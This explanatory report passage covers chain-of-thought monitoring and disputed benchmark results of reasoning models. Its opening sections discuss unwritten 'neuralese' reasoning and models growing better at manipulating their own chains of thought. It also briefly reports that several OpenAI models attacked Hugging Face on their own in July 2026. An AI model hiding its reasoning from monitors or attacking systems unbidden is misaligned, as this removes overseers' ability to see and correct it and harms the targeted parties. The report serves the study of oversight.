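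Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. A developer could therefore get similar ability and better oversight by replacing a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The customer would pay for more test-time compute to see more of the reasoning, an extra cost that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

DeepSeek's language reward makes reasoning easier to read, but it trains the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI has tried to avoid. The reward depends on which language the words are in, not on what they mean, so it gives a model little direct incentive to hide anything. A reward for acceptable content would be riskier because it could create that incentive.

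### Reasoning outside the text

In September 2026 the concern shifted from the language of a model's reasoning to whether the model needs to write its reasoning down at all. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs part of the network repeatedly before the model writes anything. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that this lets a model do more in each step of computation, so it needs to write down fewer intermediate results. Researchers call this unwritten reasoning "neuralese".

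Jakub Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim infers that Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. That is plausible, since GPT-4 could do little in one step. However, the ratio describes the depth of a step, not the share of reasoning that goes unwritten.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that many critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

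Pachocki also said on X that monitoring might become harder even without changes in architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, published days later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely on monitoring less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

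OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured what models can do without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, and so did an underlying model that was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. A year earlier, OpenAI had found from two training runs that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The November measures are indirect, and OpenAI calls them imperfect, but it expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

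## Did the models perform as their makers claimed?

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1 and o3, so outsiders judged those models mainly by their test scores. It was unclear whether the scores applied to the product on sale, since a company can test a version of a model, or use an amount of computation, that it never offers to customers. It was also unclear whether the models were reasoning at all or only repeating patterns from their training data. Even honestly reported scores could come from a model that had memorized its answers, and a model with inflated scores might still be able to reason.

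### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and Wiggers and Zeff covered the announcement together. OpenAI said the model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Expert mathematicians write the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. A program can check the answers, and Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training.

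Epoch had introduced the benchmark in November without naming OpenAI as its funder. It disclosed the funding around the time of the o3 announcement but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that an Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been told about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

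Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalizing those 50 when it published the statement, so they can't have been used to check the December score. Epoch also admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and that many of them hadn't known.

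Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it had trained on them. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Access to the problems could help a company even if it did not train on them, because the company could choose the training data or test settings that did best on them.

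Later results count against the simplest suspicion, that OpenAI trained its models on the answers. Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and withheld 20 of the 48 private ones from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of those 20, or 50%, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, or 18%. The earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of them were withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern, unless the withheld problems are much easier. But neither result shows how OpenAI trained o3.

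### The o3 that customers got

The first mismatch in scores concerned o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, noted that Epoch's own test gave 11%. OpenAI released the full o3 on April 16, and two days later Epoch published a score of about 10% for it (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

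There are several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the benchmark's methods, suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. OpenAI also tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The o3 that OpenAI tested in December was a prerelease version.

The change of problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 solved. Assuming the original 180 problems stayed in the larger set, the released o3 would have scored 16% on them even if they included all 29 it solved, well short of 25%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the margin of error on Epoch's score is about 3.5 points either way.

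OpenAI's higher score most likely came from more computation. In December, OpenAI had given two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and the lower figure is close to what Epoch later measured. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, commented under the early 2025 post that OpenAI's high scores came from far longer reasoning than users could get. He added that the models often used the extra time to catch their own mistakes.

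The gap therefore shows that customers could not buy the performance behind the 25% figure, not that OpenAI invented the score. But Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test, so nobody outside the company could confirm the result or measure its cost.

ARC Prize's evidence is stronger because it tested both versions of o3 itself. On ARC-AGI-1, the original set of visual puzzles, the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, compared with 76% for the cheaper of the two December runs. At medium effort it failed to return 7 of the 100 answers. ARC Prize marked these as wrong, but seven more correct answers would have raised the score only to 60%. At high effort the model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

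OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version that had set the record, with less test-time compute and tuning for chat and other products. It was also smaller and had a different architecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but said it had not trained the released one on the dataset directly. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and ARC Prize had no way to separate their effects.

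ARC Prize also tested the released o3 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder benchmark it introduced in March 2025. The model scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium, whereas people without special training average 60%.

### Faulty problems and newer scores

FrontierMath itself had serious faults. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released the corrected version on June 12, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

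Both of o3's scores came from the flawed version of the benchmark. In Tiers 1–3, which Epoch used to test o3, 43% of the problems needed correction or removal. If o3 could never get credit for a faulty problem, its scores of 10% and 25% on the whole set would be about 17% and 44% on the sound problems. The true adjustment is probably smaller, because o3 may sometimes have matched an incorrect answer key. The errors make o3 look weaker than it was, but they affected both OpenAI's test and Epoch's, so they don't explain the gap between the two scores.

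All the models scored higher on the corrected version of the benchmark, but their ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores of 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports 98% on Tier 4 for the model of the same name. Less than two years after a score of 25% caused a sensation, the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

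The same happened to ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second. The model also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

Test settings still greatly affect such figures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. That harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. A second harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With it, Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

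OpenAI had complained about this in August, when the table listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. It said GPT-5.6 Sol would beat Opus 5 if tested with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. ARC Prize's François Chollet replied that general settings were acceptable if every API customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue" but thought this tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

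This is an improvement on December 2024, because customers can now use the settings behind the high score. But a single number still leaves out too much, and many benchmarks have other problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently reviewed, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four. One remedy is to fix the budget in advance. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a set budget.

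### Were the early models reasoning?

In October 2024, a month after o1-preview came out, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple posted *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of grade-school word problems. They changed the names and numbers in a problem but kept the reasoning the same. A model that understands the method should do equally well on every variant, but the models did somewhat worse than their best benchmark results.

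A second test added an irrelevant detail. For example, a problem about the total price of 12 pencils might mention that three of them are blue. Adding such details lowered o1-preview's performance by 17.5%, o1-mini's by 29.1% and the worst model's by 65.7%. The researchers suggested that language models may be replicating reasoning steps from their training data. On that view, a model subtracts the three blue pencils because similar sentences usually call for subtraction.

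A common reply is that the models misread the task. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a student might also assume that the three pencils matter, and a warning in the prompt could fix the error. Testing people on the same altered problems would help distinguish poor reasoning from a reasonable assumption. The drop also varied widely between models. For o1-preview it was about a quarter of the largest drop, which suggests a weakness that training can reduce rather than a fixed limit of language models. Still, a 17.5% drop from one irrelevant sentence was a failure in a model that OpenAI had promoted for its reasoning.

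*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* raised a related objection about o3-mini. The model scored 32% on FrontierMath, but the post's author, a former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medalist, could not get it to solve a single recent IMO problem. The post's main explanation was that FrontierMath problems require a number or similar expression as the answer, while IMO problems require a proof. Problems with numerical answers often depend on a familiar idea and careful calculation, so a model can do well on them without the inventiveness that proofs require.

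On the other side is an estimate of how much reasoning models gained over ordinary ones. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's models, found the point on the curve that matched o1's score, and compared the compute at that point with GPT-4o's:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed for the reasoning model's score ÷ training compute of the ordinary model

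The estimate for GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so the gain was large relative to the extra training compute.

The range is wide because Epoch had few data points, some benchmark questions may have been in the training data, and Epoch had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Part of the gain came from test-time compute, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking. For the Claude models, Epoch attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of roughly 3, because the two multiply.

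Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when it could think at length, which is some evidence that it reasons, though a better score doesn't prove it. If the model were only recalling stored answers, the extra steps should have helped much less. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and its benefit was hard to see on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken. Epoch also warned that benchmarks favor tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best.

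In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned an analysis that found reasoning models probably had no abilities beyond those of the language models they were built on. According to the analysis, reinforcement learning only makes a model reach correct answers more quickly. Even if this is true of o3, it doesn't show what longer training on a stronger model would achieve.

### What models can do in late 2026

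AI agents have since solved major open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other is the "dying percolation conjecture", about when connected clusters in a random network become infinite. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 with a formal proof that a computer can check line by line.

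No training data contained these proofs, so recall of known solutions can't explain them. A model may well assemble a new proof from familiar steps, but mathematicians do that too. Anyone can check a formal proof without access to the model, which removes much of the problem with OpenAI's 2024 scores, although the proof doesn't show how much computation the search took.

Smaller results support the same conclusion. In First Proof, a challenge with unpublished research problems, mathematicians graded whole proofs instead of final answers. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reported that a few of the AI proofs were correct, novel and very different from the human authors' proofs, while others were correct but clunky. Mathematicians have also adopted the tools. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with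 a substantial research contribution.

*TheoPhysEval* tested calculation in physics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less, and ran five AI agents on them with and without web search:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
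| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | Flat-rate plan |

Many of the problems came from published work with the conditions changed, so the test resembled *GSM-Symbolic* at research level. One problem asked for the four-dimensional version of a calculation for five-dimensional spacetime. When they could search the web, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the sort of error the Apple researchers had described two years earlier. Astra adapted the formulas correctly. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the experts checked, they found mistakes in their own solutions.

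The agents scored about as well without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the agents have memorized much of the physics literature. The agents evidently combine memory with reasoning, since a memorized formula for the wrong number of dimensions is no use. Each agent ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

These problems apply known techniques to new cases, and Chandra and colleagues had asked contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. Earlier in their research, people have to choose a worthwhile question and replace it with a better one if it proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues have the impression from their own experience, not from measurements, that agents are poor at changing direction in this way and tend to propose problems full of details that people find uninteresting.

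In October 2026, Epoch measured something similar by giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They give several reasons why benchmarks can overstate ability at real work, including that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

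The conclusion was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's overall index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a small organization with unusual work, so the result may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on tasks from a real workplace.

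The remaining doubt about reasoning therefore concerns judgment in open-ended work, where no answer key or proof checker can correct the model. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The gaps were harder to describe because simple errors and made-up facts no longer caused them.
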